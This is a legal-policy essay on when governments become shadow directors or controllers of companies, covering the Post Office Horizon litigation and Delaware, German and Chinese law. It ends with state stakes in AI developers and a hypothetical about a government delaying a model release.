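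They replied a week later in BEIS's *Post Office Limited litigation* (2019), addressed to Clark and to Kelly Tolhurst, the minister responsible for postal affairs. They wrote that it was "perfectly proper" for a shareholder to express views, but that ministers should take care not to "risk being regarded as shadow directors", who could be personally liable. Lawyers at BEIS and UKGI agreed the text.

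The same advice recommended that ministers do more. Its seven options included:

- challenging the board to review its legal strategy and consider an early settlement;
- commissioning the company to plan a compensation fund;
- saying in public that ministers wanted justice for claimants with valid claims;
- putting a government lawyer on the board's litigation committee, as a director or an observer;
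- asking the chair of BEIS's audit committee to examine the company's strategy.

Officials thought these steps would send the Post Office a clear signal without making anyone a shadow director. Clark wanted all seven steps, according to an email from his private secretary (Lowe 2019, in *Post Office Litigation*). Officials also expected Tolhurst to raise the matter at a board meeting in July, and did not suggest that this was dangerous.

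The warning may have affected ministers' wording. An earlier draft of BEIS's *Post Office Limited litigation* proposed that ministers challenge the board to "change" its strategy, while the final version says "review". Neither version gives a reason for the different wording, but "review" sounds less like an instruction. The speaking notes for Tolhurst's meeting with the company's chair, in BEIS's *Meeting with Tim Parker and Alisdair Cameron (Post Office Limited)* (2019), are similarly gentle. They call early settlement the department's "preference" and "encourage" the company to accept some of the court's criticisms.

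BEIS's annex *Options for Minister to consider* rated the options by risk and gave guidance to the board a low risk of shadow directorship. It also argued that commissioning a plan for compensation would reduce the risk, because the Post Office ought to be doing that work anyway. This reasoning is doubtful, because a direction counts towards shadow directorship whether or not it is sensible.

The officials probably overstated the risk. Their advice did not mention the 2015 exemption, which would have let ministers advise the board as often as they liked to settle. Even a direct order would have been a single instruction to a board that had just disappointed ministers twice, which is poor evidence that the board habitually obeyed them. A claim against Clark personally was also unlikely.

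Clark had also asked for what he called "nuclear" options: dismissing the board, publicly denouncing the company's case, or taking over the litigation. Officials advised against these for the time being. Legal risk was probably one reason, since they recommended the milder options partly because those avoided it. Most of their stated objections were practical. New leaders would disrupt the business, and public criticism would weaken the company's hand in settlement talks. To take over the case, BEIS would have needed the Post Office's agreement and outside lawyers, and the company might have asked the department to pay for any settlement.

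In *First Witness Statement of Rt. Hon Greg Clark* (2024), Clark says he agreed to hold these options back because a leaderless Post Office would have put services such as benefit payments at risk. Company law did not stop him from dismissing the board. The articles let ministers appoint and remove any director. They contained no explicit power to instruct the board, but the government, as sole owner, could have added one.

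Clark left office in July, and the Post Office settled the claim in December.

### The attempt to remove the judge

In March 2019 the Post Office decided to ask the judge to step down, which is known as a recusal application. This at first looks like a better example of fear of legal liability. Tolhurst told the inquiry that ministers had "grave concerns" and tried to discourage the application, the Law Gazette reported. But government lawyers advised that she and Tom Cooper, UKGI's nominee on the board, should stay out of the formal decision. Cooper attended the 20 March board meeting that approved the application but took no part in the decision.

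Government lawyers had a different concern, the separation of powers. Richard Watson, then UKGI's general counsel, advised Cooper at the time and described that advice to the inquiry in *First Witness Statement of Richard Graeme Watson* (Watson, 2024). He said the lawyers were concerned that if the government's representative helped decide whether to challenge a judge's impartiality, it might look as though ministers were attacking the courts. BEIS also wanted to avoid the board making its decision conditional on Tolhurst's approval. Chisholm (2019), the department's most senior official, wrote in an email that it should keep a "distinct and detached position" so that it would be free to deal with the consequences.

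Shadow directorship would have been a weak reason for Cooper to stand aside anyway, because he had only one vote on the board. If anything, his duty to give the company his independent judgment was a reason to take part. Cooper had been pressing the Post Office to consider settling since the previous year, so the board made one of its worst decisions without the director perhaps most likely to question it.

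Cooper was active outside that decision. Watson says that Cooper encouraged the board to move towards settlement and replace its legal team, and that some people at the company thought him too involved in management. Watson attended the litigation committee as an observer. He asked questions and explained what would interest ministers, but left the decisions to the members because he had no vote. A draft annex to the June advice, BEIS's *Option for Ministers to consider*, had identified a risk of shadow directorship if a lawyer observing the committee gave it instructions.

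### What the nominee could pass on

Directors' duties, as distinct from shadow directorship, did affect how the government arranged its access to boards. The Shareholder Executive, UKGI's predecessor, generally did not put its own staff on the boards of state-owned companies, preferring to send observers. UKGI's undated handbook, *Corporate Governance, Management and Incentivisation*, explains that keeping staff off boards avoided conflicts between their work for the shareholder and the duties of a director.

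The Post Office became an exception in 2012, when Susannah Storey joined its board as the first government nominee. UKGI's *Preliminary Internal Review into the Post Office and the Horizon IT System* records that she was deliberately kept off the team that oversaw the company, and that the team did not see her board papers. The government was negotiating the Post Office's funding at the time, and the company did not want one of the negotiators present when it discussed its position.

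That is a good reason to withhold papers about funding, but not to withhold everything else, and it left the team relying largely on what the company chose to tell it, though Storey met the head of the team regularly. The arrangement ended in 2014, when Storey's successor, Richard Callard, held both jobs.

Later disputes were about legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential. Watson understood that the Post Office had been very reluctant to share its lawyers' advice on the sub-postmasters' claim, and had tried to restrict what the nominee could tell his colleagues at UKGI. According to Clark, Chisholm had to insist in 2018 before the company would supply even factual updates in writing. A protocol on sharing information had largely solved the problem by the time Watson arrived that July.

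In this case the company resisted, but the government, as its owner, could overcome that resistance. Before 2012, the Post Office's articles even released its directors from their duty of confidentiality when they gave the government information it had requested.

Important information also failed to reach ministers for other reasons. In February 2016 the barrister Jonathan Swift recommended that the Post Office take advice on whether to disclose a report by the accountants Deloitte to the people it had prosecuted. The following month Tim Parker, the company's chair, wrote to the responsible minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, and assured her that the company's approach to disclosure was proper, without mentioning the recommendation. Watson learned only in 2020 that Swift's written advice existed, although the government had a nominee on the board throughout.

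### A policy with reasons of its own

The government decided to keep its distance from the Post Office long before it had a nominee on the board. The Department for Business and Trade, which succeeded BEIS, told the inquiry in its closing statement that this had been policy since 1969, when the Post Office became a public corporation. The Post Office was not yet an ordinary company, so the policy cannot have begun as a precaution against liability under the Companies Act. In July 1999 a minister told Parliament that contracts with sub-postmasters were a matter for the Post Office's board and managers, and that it would be inappropriate for ministers to get involved in individual disputes.

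The department's reasons for the policy would apply even if the law did not recognise shadow directors. About a hundred ministers share responsibility for 423 agencies and other public bodies. Few of these ministers have run a large business, and they may be tempted to make commercial decisions for party advantage. Good managers may also not want a job in which a politician can overrule them at any moment.

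The department also warned that a minister who intervenes in operations may become a shadow director, without the insurance that directors normally have. It conceded that none of this seemed to have dissuaded ministers from getting involved when they thought it right. The concession is fairly persuasive, because the department was apologising for its inaction and blaming the law would have been convenient.

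Clark is the best witness for the opposite view. He says that officials gave "regular warnings" about shadow directorship, although the only example he quotes is the advice of June 2019. He also explains that BEIS was unusually careful because it was responsible for company law, including the disqualification of directors, and it would have been embarrassing for the department to break the rules itself.

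Clark believes officials sincerely thought company law required them to stay out of operating decisions. The law may therefore have influenced them more as a general assumption than through advice on particular decisions. His briefing on taking office in 2016 described the Post Office as having a "fiduciary Board", which he took to mean that each director owed undivided loyalty to the company. Directors do owe that duty, but it does not prevent a minister from asking why so many sub-postmasters appeared to be stealing.

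For most of Clark's time in office, officials relied on two other arguments. One was that only the courts could decide whether the convictions were safe and who was right about Horizon. The other was that the computer system and the sub-postmasters' contracts were "operational". The Department for Business and Trade now accepts that officials often treated the line between strategy and operations as "inflexible dogma", when in practice it is a matter of degree.

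Margot James, the postal minister from 2016 to early 2018, told the inquiry there was a strong argument for looking more closely at operational matters, especially once they led to group litigation. The Guardian's *I wish I had intervened when Post Office resisted lawsuit over Horizon* (2024) reports that she regretted following the line taken by the Post Office and UKGI.

### Whether distance hid the scandal

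Flora Page, a barrister for some of the sub-postmasters, told the inquiry that people had gone to prison "with no real scrutiny" (Conway, *Why weren't concerns over the plight of sub-postmasters listened to?*). On this view, the policy let ministers treat a possible miscarriage of justice as a dispute between a company and its contractors.

UKGI's *Closing Submissions on Behalf of UK Government Investments* put most of the blame on the Post Office's executives and board. They describe three levels of governance: executives must report risks honestly, the board must question what they report, and the shareholder must oversee both. The executives insisted that Horizon was robust, and the board did not question them hard enough. A shareholder that depends on the same people for information will then struggle to discover the truth. UKGI denied that any of its staff had knowingly concealed defects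 or wrongful convictions.

This is partly right, since a minister who telephoned the chief executive every week would have heard the same assurances. But the government could also have listened to the sub-postmasters, who had been complaining for years. UKGI admitted that it had been too ready to believe the company and dismiss them, and apologised. When government policy leaves a dispute to the company, officials can easily accept the company's account of it.

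The usual reply is that ministers cannot run such companies. Pat McFadden, a former postal minister, told the inquiry that there were too many public bodies for ministers to act as "shadow chief executives", according to The Independent. He suggested that a separate body might step in if one "goes rogue". Mark Russell, who used to run UKGI, said in a statement published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that departments lack the resources to scrutinise specialised executives effectively, so they rely on boards.

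This is a good argument against ministers choosing accounting software, but a weaker one against ministers ordering an independent investigation when hundreds of people make the same complaint. The measures Clark approved in June 2019 did not require him to manage any post offices. The law on shadow directors would not have prevented a minister from taking similar steps years earlier.

Clark wants Parliament to create a "Public Interest Company", in which ministers could share decisions with the board without risking personal liability. The Institute of Directors supports the idea, according to the Department for Business and Trade. Clark also objects that UKGI answered to the Treasury while BEIS was responsible for the Post Office, and wants departments to have direct authority over the body that manages their shares.

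A new kind of company may not be necessary. Parliament could give ministers a statutory power to direct the Post Office on specified subjects, as it did with British Steel, and existing law would already exempt directions given under that power. Parliament would still have to decide which subjects to include, and a minister would still have to notice that something was wrong.

The UK government's *Green paper future of Post Office* says that this is not the right time for a significant change to the ownership model, though it raises the possibility of later turning the Post Office into a mutual or giving it a charter. According to Legal Futures' *Senior lawyer "should decide if Post Office compensation is full and fair"*, the first part of the inquiry's report made recommendations about compensation, which is a separate matter from how closely ministers should supervise the company.

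## Governments as controllers in the United States, Germany and China

The BEIS officials' 2019 warning to ministers about shadow directorship was based on UK company law. American, German and Chinese law mostly focus on whoever controls a company, usually a large shareholder, and can hold that controller liable for using control to harm the company. A state can also be a controller. In a case over the US government's rescue of the insurer AIG, an American court excused a federal body from a controller's duties because they conflicted with its public purpose. German courts treat the same conflict as a reason to protect the company from the state.

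### Delaware's controlling stockholders

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs the duties of their directors and shareholders, wherever the companies do business. An ordinary shareholder may vote purely in its own interest, but a controlling shareholder owes fiduciary duties to the company and to the other shareholders.

Delaware judges traditionally found control where a shareholder had more than half of the votes, or had fewer but actually ran the company's affairs. In *Kahn v Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), the French telecoms group Alcatel owned 43.3 per cent of Lynch. One of Alcatel's nominees told the other directors that they had to do what Alcatel wanted, and they gave way. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that Alcatel was in control.

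If a controller made a deal with the company, a court could require the controller to prove that both the price and the process were "entirely fair". By 2024 many companies thought that judges were applying this test too widely. That January, a judge treated Elon Musk, who had 21.9 per cent of Tesla's votes, as the company's controller in negotiations over his own pay. Later that year, the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *In re Match Group* extended the test to more of controllers' dealings, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026).

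The legislature responded with Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025. Under the amended section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a person is a controlling stockholder only if they:

- own or control a majority of the votes in elections of directors;
- have a right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board; or
- have at least a third of those votes and the power to manage the company's affairs, so that their position is equivalent to a majority owner's.

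Shareholders who act together under an agreement can meet the definition as a group.

For a government, the one-third minimum matters most. A state that owns 30 per cent of a company and chooses two of its nine directors is not a controlling stockholder in Delaware, even if the whole board has followed its instructions for years. In the UK, those facts could make it a shadow director. Pioneer, with 42 per cent of Giant and a large say in its management and finances, would still risk being treated as a controlling stockholder in Delaware. A claimant could also sue a smaller shareholder for knowingly helping the directors to breach their duties, but would first have to prove the breach.

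A controller can now protect most of its dealings with the company. Section 144 provides a "safe harbour" if a committee of disinterested directors approves the deal, or if disinterested shareholders approve it by a majority of the votes they cast. Whoever approves the deal must know the material facts, and a committee must have the power to reject it. A controller that wants to buy out the other shareholders needs both approvals for this protection. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to get at least one approval for any transaction with a controller. Without approval, the controller can still try to prove that the deal was fair.

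The amendments also rule out damages against a controller for mere carelessness, but still allow them for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit. If a government that controls a chipmaker made it sell to the army at a loss, the government would be putting its own priorities ahead of the company's. The claim would therefore concern loyalty, and the new limit on damages would probably not protect the government.

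Academics objected that the bill interfered with the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, whose powers the state constitution protects. Shareholders took up the argument soon after the bill passed, according to the blog post *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026). The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected it on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v Clearway Energy Group*. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the safe harbours do not unconstitutionally deprive the Court of Chancery of its jurisdiction, and that the legislature could apply them to claims that had arisen before the bill passed. A government that controlled a Delaware company before 2025 can therefore generally rely on the new rules, unless somebody had sued by 17 February 2025.

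### The rescue of AIG

In September 2008 AIG was running out of cash. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts that insured other firms against losses on debt, and those firms were demanding collateral. On 16 September, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered AIG an $85 billion loan facility at an initial interest rate of 14.5 per cent. In return, AIG had to give the federal government about 80 per cent of its common stock, through a trust. The only alternative was bankruptcy, so the directors accepted. Two days later they replaced the chief executive with Edward Liddy.

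Starr International was AIG's principal shareholder at the time. Its chairman was Maurice Greenberg, who had led AIG for nearly four decades until 2005, as Stempel (2014) reported for Reuters. Starr sued the New York Fed in November 2011, too late to challenge the original agreement, so it challenged how the bank had used its influence afterwards. It alleged that the New York Fed controlled Liddy. It also complained that a special vehicle, funded jointly by the New York Fed and AIG, bought $62 billion of assets from AIG's trading partners at full value, although many would have accepted less.

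Starr also complained about how the state got its shares. The trust held preferred stock that it could convert into common stock, but AIG did not have enough authorised common stock left to issue. In June 2009 the shareholders rejected a proposal to authorise more. According to Starr, AIG then got round that vote with a reverse stock split, which turned every 20 existing shares into one.

To see why this worked, suppose a company may issue 100 shares and has issued 60. A newcomer who is to own 80 per cent needs 240 new shares, but only 40 are available. If the company merges every 20 existing shares into one, the old shareholders have three shares between them and the newcomer needs only 12. Raising the limit required the common shareholders' approval, but the trust could vote on a reverse split, and it had most of the votes.

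The trial judge dismissed Starr's claims in *Starr Intern. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (Engelmayer, 2012), holding that Starr had not alleged enough to show that the New York Fed owed AIG fiduciary duties under Delaware law, and that federal law displaced any such duties. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit agreed about federal law, so it did not decide whether the New York Fed had been a fiduciary.

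Congress allows people to sue federal reserve banks, so the New York Fed could not rely on the federal government's immunity. Walker (2014), writing for the appeals court in *Starr International Co., Inc. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York*, explained that judge-made federal law replaces state law where a "uniquely federal" interest is at stake and state law significantly conflicts with it. Delaware law would have required a fiduciary to put AIG and its shareholders first. The New York Fed could not fully do that while also preventing harm to the economy, which was its task in making an emergency loan under a statute meant for "unusual and exigent circumstances".

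Starr replied that the New York Fed had gone beyond its powers. Walker thought this made no difference to whether Delaware law applied, because Starr had found no case that limited the protection to a federal body's lawful acts. The New York Fed was therefore better protected than a UK minister, who may lose the exemption for statutory functions by giving an instruction the statute does not authorise.

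Starr also sued the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government, and had more success there at first. In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler held that the New York Fed had no legal power to demand AIG's shares as the price of a loan. He awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would have lost their whole investment. In 2017 another federal appeals court set aside the finding in Starr's favour because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. The Standish family had a similar difficulty when they tried to recover for what RBS had done to Bowlplex.

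The Second Circuit's ruling may not protect the federal government in every case where it owns shares. Walker limited his conclusion to "this suit" and stressed the severity of the crisis. He also cited *Kimbell Foods*, in which the Supreme Court applied ordinary state commercial law in a dispute over government loans to small businesses and farmers because that law did not conflict with any federal interest. If the Treasury held 40 per cent of a profitable chipmaker for ten years, a court might find *Kimbell Foods* a closer comparison than the rescue of AIG. The Treasury could still claim sovereign immunity unless Congress had waived it.

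A foreign government that controlled a Delaware company could not use the argument that succeeded in *Starr*, because it would not be carrying out federal policy.

### How the German state became an "enterprise"

After war broke out between Israel and its neighbours in October 1973 and several Arab countries cut their oil production, the West German federal government decided to build up a larger national oil company. It bought a majority of Gelsenberg AG and transferred the shares to another energy company, VEBA, to hold on its behalf. The state owned 43.7 per cent of VEBA.

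Walter Bayer describes the VEBA/Gelsenberg case in a chapter of *Der Staat als Aktionär* (The State as Shareholder), edited by Kalss, Fleischer and Vogt (2019). By 1975 VEBA owned 96.1 per cent of Gelsenberg. German law let a company that owned at least 95 per cent of another absorb it into its group and compensate the remaining shareholders with its own shares. If another party dominated the absorbing company, that company also had to offer them cash, so that they did not have to swap shares in one dominated company for shares in another. VEBA offered only shares. An investors' association challenged this, and the courts had to decide whether the Federal Republic dominated VEBA.

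Under the Stock Corporation Act, only an "enterprise" can dominate a company in this sense. Legislators left out private investors with a single large holding because such investors usually gain when the company does. Before 1977, most scholars thought the state was not an enterprise either, or was one only in narrow circumstances. Among them, Herbert Wiedemann and Klaus-Peter Martens argued that the state's public-law aims put it outside the rules. Volker Emmerich thought the rules should apply to it.

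The Federal Court of Justice reasoned that the rules exist to protect a company, its minority shareholders and its creditors from anyone who might sacrifice the company to another interest. A shareholder is therefore an enterprise if its business interests outside the company are strong enough to cause serious concern that it will sacrifice the company to them. The Federal Republic clearly had such interests. It was producing and distributing coal through several companies it controlled, according to the European Commission's decision on the purchase of Gelsenberg. The court held in October 1977 that the state was an enterprise and that VEBA was dependent on it.

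The danger of a conflict was enough to entitle Gelsenberg's shareholders to a cash alternative, and the court did not need to find that the state had ever harmed VEBA. Twenty years later, on 17 March 1997, the court held in a case about the state of Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen that a public body can be an enterprise even if it controls only one company. A public body can have a conflict without a second business because it may use the company for political ends. *Unternehmensbegriff und Konzernorganisationsrecht* (Mülbert 1999) examines the 1997 decision at length.

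Like Pioneer at Giant, a state can dominate a German company with less than half of the shares if enough other shareholders stay away from meetings. The federal government indirectly held 30.5 per cent of Deutsche Post, but holders of at least 67 per cent attended the company's meetings. The government was therefore a few points short of a majority, and the Federal Court of Justice held that it was not in control.

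A government with too few votes to control a company alone can gain control through agreements with other shareholders. Bayer's chapter in Kalss and colleagues gives the example of the shipping company Hapag-Lloyd. Hamburg had only 13.9 per cent of the votes, but it had made a voting agreement with two large private shareholders, so the law attributed 71.56 per cent to it.

### Sections 311 and 317

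If a state dominates a German stock corporation, section 311 of the Stock Corporation Act forbids it to use its influence to the company's disadvantage unless it compensates the company. Suppose the federal government dominates a train manufacturer and in May gets it to sell trains to a public railway for €20 million less than they are worth. The government has until the end of the financial year to give the company an equivalent benefit, such as a sufficiently profitable order, or grant it a legal right to a specified benefit of that kind.

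If the government does neither, section 317 makes it liable to the company for the loss. Shareholders can sue for payment to the company and claim for any separate loss of their own. The government has a defence if a conscientious manager of an independent company would have agreed to the same terms. The government cannot count cheaper rail travel as compensation for the €20 million, because compensation has to benefit the company.

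These sections apply only where the company has not signed a domination agreement. Such an agreement lets the dominant enterprise give the company binding instructions, even harmful ones if they serve the wider group. It plays a similar role to articles of association that let a UK government direct a board, except that the dominant enterprise must cover the company's annual losses.

Most British claimants have to reconstruct a minister's influence from emails and minutes. In Germany, the managers of a dependent company must write a report every year on its dealings with the dominant enterprise and on anything it did at that enterprise's instigation, and must state whether the company was compensated. The auditors and the supervisory board, which oversees the managers, check the report. The other shareholders normally see only the managers' concluding statement.

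Section 317 also makes the dominant enterprise's legal representatives liable if they caused the harmful act. This is easy to apply to a parent company's directors, but it is less clear how it applies to a minister.

Companies have used German law against the state. In 2000 the state-owned bank KfW sold Deutsche Telekom shares to the public, and Telekom took responsibility for the prospectus. American investors sued, and Telekom settled for about $120 million. It then claimed the money from KfW and the Federal Republic. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice held that Telekom should not have taken on the prospectus risk for a selling shareholder without an indemnity. The court relied mainly on the rule that a company may not return capital to its shareholders, which applies to both private and public owners.

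Such disputes are likely to be rarer now, because the state has sold many of its shareholdings. Bayer counts 27 listed companies in which a single public body had a majority in 1991, and six in 2017. In some of the 27, the public body had a majority only because attendance at shareholder meetings was low.

### China's articles 180 and 192

China's revised Company Law, in force since 1 July 2024, comes closer to the British approach. Article 180 sets out directors' duties of loyalty and diligence and extends them to a controlling shareholder or "actual controller" who is not a director but in fact carries on the company's affairs. This resembles the rule on de facto directors, but it covers only controllers, so it would not cover a consultant who took a director's decisions without controlling the company.

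Article 192 makes a controlling shareholder or actual controller jointly and severally liable with a director or senior manager if it instructs that person to do something that harms the company or its shareholders.

For a state that controls a company, the Chinese rule is stricter than the UK's definition of a shadow director. The claimant does not have to prove a habit of obedience or show that most of the board obeyed. One instruction to one director may be enough if it causes harm. The minister who telephoned Ali about the factory was unlikely to make the UK government a shadow director, but a Chinese controller that made the same call could be liable if the vote damaged the company.

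The difficulty is proving control. Article 265 defines a controlling shareholder as one with more than half of the capital or shares, or with enough votes to have a major influence on shareholders' resolutions. It defines an actual controller as someone who can in fact direct the company's conduct through investment, agreements or other arrangements. China's Supreme People's Court has told judges they may apply articles 180 and 192 to conduct before July 2024. Delaware's new law also applies retrospectively, but its retrospective effect mostly helped controllers.

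Neither article exempts the state. The Company Law does provide that state-controlled companies are not related parties merely because the state controls both of them. This helps them under the rules on related-party dealings but does not excuse a harmful instruction. Article 170 also gives Communist Party organisations a leading role in state-funded companies, including discussion of major business decisions. If an instruction came from the Party committee and not from the shareholder, a claimant would have to show that the committee, or the body behind it, was an actual controller.

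### Board seats for one per cent

The Chinese state has also gained influence over technology companies through stakes far too small to look like control. These "special management shares", often called golden shares, usually amount to about 1 per cent of an operating subsidiary and come with a board seat. In 2020 an arm of the China Internet Investment Fund, set up by the internet regulator and the finance ministry, bought 1 per cent of a subsidiary of the social media company Weibo for about 10.7 million yuan. It gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and to veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. In 2021 a state-owned company took 1 per cent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and also appointed one of three directors.

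A holder like this is plainly not a controlling shareholder by size. It might be an actual controller if the subsidiary's managers routinely did what the holder's nominee director told them. A veto is weaker evidence of control because it lets the state block decisions but not make them. If the director vetoed a profitable video service, the other shareholders would struggle to show that he had directed the company's conduct rather than merely used a right they had agreed to.

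The state also does not need the board seat to influence a company. A Chinese internet regulator can order a platform to remove content even if the state owns no shares in it, and a platform that complies is obeying a regulator rather than a shareholder. The seat mainly gives the state earlier information and a chance to object before a decision is final. Articles 180 and 192 are therefore likely to be more useful against a founder with 60 per cent than against a state fund with 1 per cent. No judgment against a state shareholder under either article appears to have been reported, and a shareholder bringing the first case would have to do so in courts that work under the Party's leadership.

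### The same instruction under each law

| | Delaware | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | A controlling stockholder, with at least a third of the votes or a right to choose most of the board | A dominant enterprise, including a public body | A controlling shareholder or actual controller |
| For what | Disloyalty, bad faith or an improper benefit | A disadvantage that it caused and did not make good by the end of the year | Breaching a director's duties while running the company, or instructing a director or manager to harm it |
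| Whether the state is spared | Federal bodies may be, if the duty conflicts with federal policy | No | Not by either article, but apparently untested |

The government that owned 40 per cent of the battery company told its nominee, Clark, to vote for a contract that would lose the company £10 million. The outcome for the company would differ between the United States, Germany and China.

A 40 per cent holding exceeds Delaware's one-third minimum, but a government with one director out of seven and no part in running the business probably lacks the managerial power that the definition also requires. If it had that power, it could seek protection by having a committee of disinterested directors approve the contract. The committee would need to know, as Clark did, that the department planned no further orders. If it approved the contract in the hope of such orders, it would not have had the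 material facts.

In Germany, the government would dominate the company if less than 80 per cent of the shares were usually voted. It would then have to make good the £10 million by the end of the year. It would find it hard to argue that an independent manager would have signed to get orders that were never coming.

In China, a court would ask whether a 40 per cent shareholding gave the government a major influence over shareholders' resolutions, which is likely unless another shareholder has more. If it did, and Clark followed the government's instructions, the company could claim the whole £10 million from the government or from her.

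## A government with nominees at an AI company

The Chinese state took a board seat at a subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops AI models. The UK instead buys small stakes in AI companies through a venture fund, and members of the US Congress want to put government evaluators inside such companies.

### Who holds what

The UK fund, Sovereign AI, has £500 million. Its legal shareholder is British Technology Investments Ltd (BTI), a government-owned company. An MP asked what part ministers would play in approving investments. In May 2026 the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in response that an independent committee would make the vast majority of decisions and that BTI's board might decide exceptional cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). He did not mention any role for ministers.

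Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) promises early-stage investments of up to £10 million, on market terms and alongside private investors. It does not mention board or observer seats, but venture investors often ask for one or the other, so "market terms" could include them. When the fund opened, the law firm Bristows said in *State capital meets supercomputing* that its terms were not yet clear, and noted that other national funds often want companies to keep their research in the country. The fund has also signed five "right of first refusal" deals, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund*. Such a right normally gives an investor the first chance to buy shares, but no say in how the company is run.

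The fund's known stakes are probably tiny. One is in Ineffable Intelligence, which is building AI that learns for itself instead of from human data. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the amount confidential in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, but the law firm Ashurst, which advised the fund, puts the whole funding round at $1.1 billion. In November 2026 the fund joined a round of more than £500 million that valued the chip designer Fractile at over £5 billion (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). At that valuation, £10 million buys at most 0.2 per cent. Later that month the fund and the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund invested in Agon, a maker of autonomous defence systems (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment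 Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026).

The National Wealth Fund has more money but a different purpose. HM Treasury tells it in the *Framework Document* (2026) to invest in "capital-intensive projects, businesses or assets", a description that fits data centres better than software companies. Its first support for UK computing capacity went to DataVita, a Scottish data centre operator, according to the fund's *DataVita secures 300 million for data centre rollout in Scotland*.

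State investors elsewhere have bought stakes in developers directly. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, invested in Mistral's 2025 funding round, and Abu Dhabi's MGX backed OpenAI in 2024. In the United States, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times story cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Days later, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). A 5 per cent stake is far below the third of the votes that Delaware now requires for a minority shareholder to count as a controller.

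### Government evaluators instead of directors

The SAFE AI Act would give the US government a presence inside AI companies without shares or board seats. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. According to the announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. A discussion draft followed, but the bill is not law.

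*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that under the draft, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a minimum of human oversight. The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the draft would take effect after 18 months. Two competing bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave the testing to independent organisations.

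An evaluator who reports test results to a regulator is not doing a director's job. The power to block a release affects the company more than most board votes do, but it comes from a statute, and the company knows who is using it. If the UK passed a similar law, the 2015 exemption for statutory functions would cover orders given under that law.

### Larkfield AI, an invented example

No known British stake comes close to giving the state control of an AI developer, so this section uses a hypothetical company, Larkfield AI Ltd, which develops language models in Manchester. The state owns 30 per cent through a company like BTI, and founders and private investors own the rest. The state has named two of the seven directors: Dunn, a civil servant, and Ellis, a retired software executive. No Act gives ministers special powers over Larkfield.

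| What the state does | Does it become a director? | Exemption | Main evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a letter of priorities | No | Ministerial | The letter |
| Privately orders its nominees to delay a release | No | None, but it does not need one | Call records and the nominees' own accounts |
| Repeatedly gives orders that the whole board obeys | Probably a shadow director | None | Emails and board minutes |
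| Has an official approve training runs | Usually not, but possibly a de facto director | None for a de facto director | Signed approvals and the company's computer logs |
| Offers computing power on conditions | No, if it keeps to the contract | Possibly the statutory one, if an Act authorises the offer | The contract |
| Makes a statutory order | No | Statutory | The order |

#### A published letter of priorities

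Each April the AI minister publishes a letter to Larkfield's board. In it, the minister asks the company to favour medical research, keep its main laboratory in the UK and let government scientists test new models before release. The directors discuss the letter and usually do most of what the minister asks.

This letter is guidance from a minister, so the ministerial exemption covers it however faithfully the board follows it. The exemption would not cover the same letter if the state's holding company wrote it on its own initiative, because that company is not a minister. The holding company also could not use the exemption for parent companies, since a 30 per cent shareholder with two of the seven directors is not Larkfield's parent. The minister would weaken his position by asking the board to confirm by June that it had complied, because people do not usually have to report that they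 have complied with advice.

Dunn and Ellis may explain the letter to the other directors and treat the government's goodwill as useful to Larkfield. If one of the priorities would harm the company, they should vote against it. The private shareholders can also read the letter, so they know what the state wants before the board votes.

#### A private order to delay a release

Larkfield plans to release a model on 1 March. In late February the minister telephones Dunn and Ellis and orders them to get the release delayed by three months, because the security services fear that criminals could use the model to find flaws in banking software. Three of the other directors want to release it on time, and two want more testing. Dunn and Ellis vote for delay, which wins four to three. Larkfield loses a £12 million contract that depended on a March release.

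The state has not become a shadow director by giving one order to two of the seven directors, but its nominees are at risk. If they voted for delay only because the minister told them to, they breached their duty of independent judgment, and since their votes were decisive, Larkfield can connect the breach to the lost contract.

The nominees could also have lawfully voted for delay. A wave of bank fraud traced to Larkfield's model might cost the company far more than £12 million in claims and lost customers, and a director who honestly concluded this could vote for delay. At an AI developer, a government's safety concern will often be a commercial concern too. Clark, the nominee at the battery company, had no comparable business reason to obey her minister.

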